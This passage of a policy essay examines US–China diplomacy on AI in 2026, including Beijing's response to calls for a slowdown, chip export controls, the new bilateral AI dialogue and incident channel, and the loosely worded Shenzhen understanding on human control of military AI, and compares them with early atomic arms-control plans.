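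On 14 September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development, two days after Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for one. Amodei wanted China to cooperate in a worldwide slowdown, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. In the quoted passage, Guo does not say whether China would slow down under fairer terms.

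The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". When the United States accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, China's Commerce Ministry replied that many companies use the method and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry." Gromyko made much the same charge about the atomic plan in 1947. The distillation dispute also shows how far Washington is from the more generous sharing plans, since it objects to China taking some of what those plans would give China.

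In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That September the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that AI must remain under human control and that countries should prevent lethal weapons that work without human intervention. He also asked for an "open, inclusive, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for developing technology, as CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports. Xi has called for a governance framework among developing countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

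Beijing therefore wants the leader to stop holding China back and to share more widely. This is a smaller demand than Gromyko's sequence, in which the leader disarms first, but it still falls mostly on the United States. Ma's ban on autonomous weapons would restrict China too, but none of these proposals commits China to capping its training runs or opening its data centres to inspectors. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, which gives outsiders more than the leading American companies do, but this is a business strategy they could abandon.

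### The dialogue and the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin talks on AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), these would be the first under the Trump administration. Biden's officials had held one round in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent attributed the new talks to the American lead in AI, while Chinese state media, according to Asia Times, said Washington wanted them because it feared losing that lead.

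At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China committed in writing to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

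The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November is vaguer. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents want people to have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and do not want AI to act on its own in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might not. Rediff (2026) reports his account alongside one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Xinhua passage it quotes does not mention military decisions.

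VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower but easier to hold someone to. The American military is expanding its use of autonomous systems and announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in the military's use of AI, but Congress had not passed either by late November.

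These agreements hardly count as a first stage. Neither government gives up a chip, a model or a planned training run, and completing one step does not commit them to another. Either could withdraw at any time and be no worse off than before. That made the agreements easy to reach, but it also makes them a poor test of good faith, and Acheson wanted the first stage to provide such a test in 1946. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

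The dialogue could still prepare for a first stage. Two countries can't agree to limit dangerous models until they share a way of testing them. If they also listed the events each must report, such as training runs above a certain size, they could use the incident channel to build a record of compliance before either gave anything up. These reports would be more useful if inspectors could check them against the known data centres, but neither government has offered to allow this.
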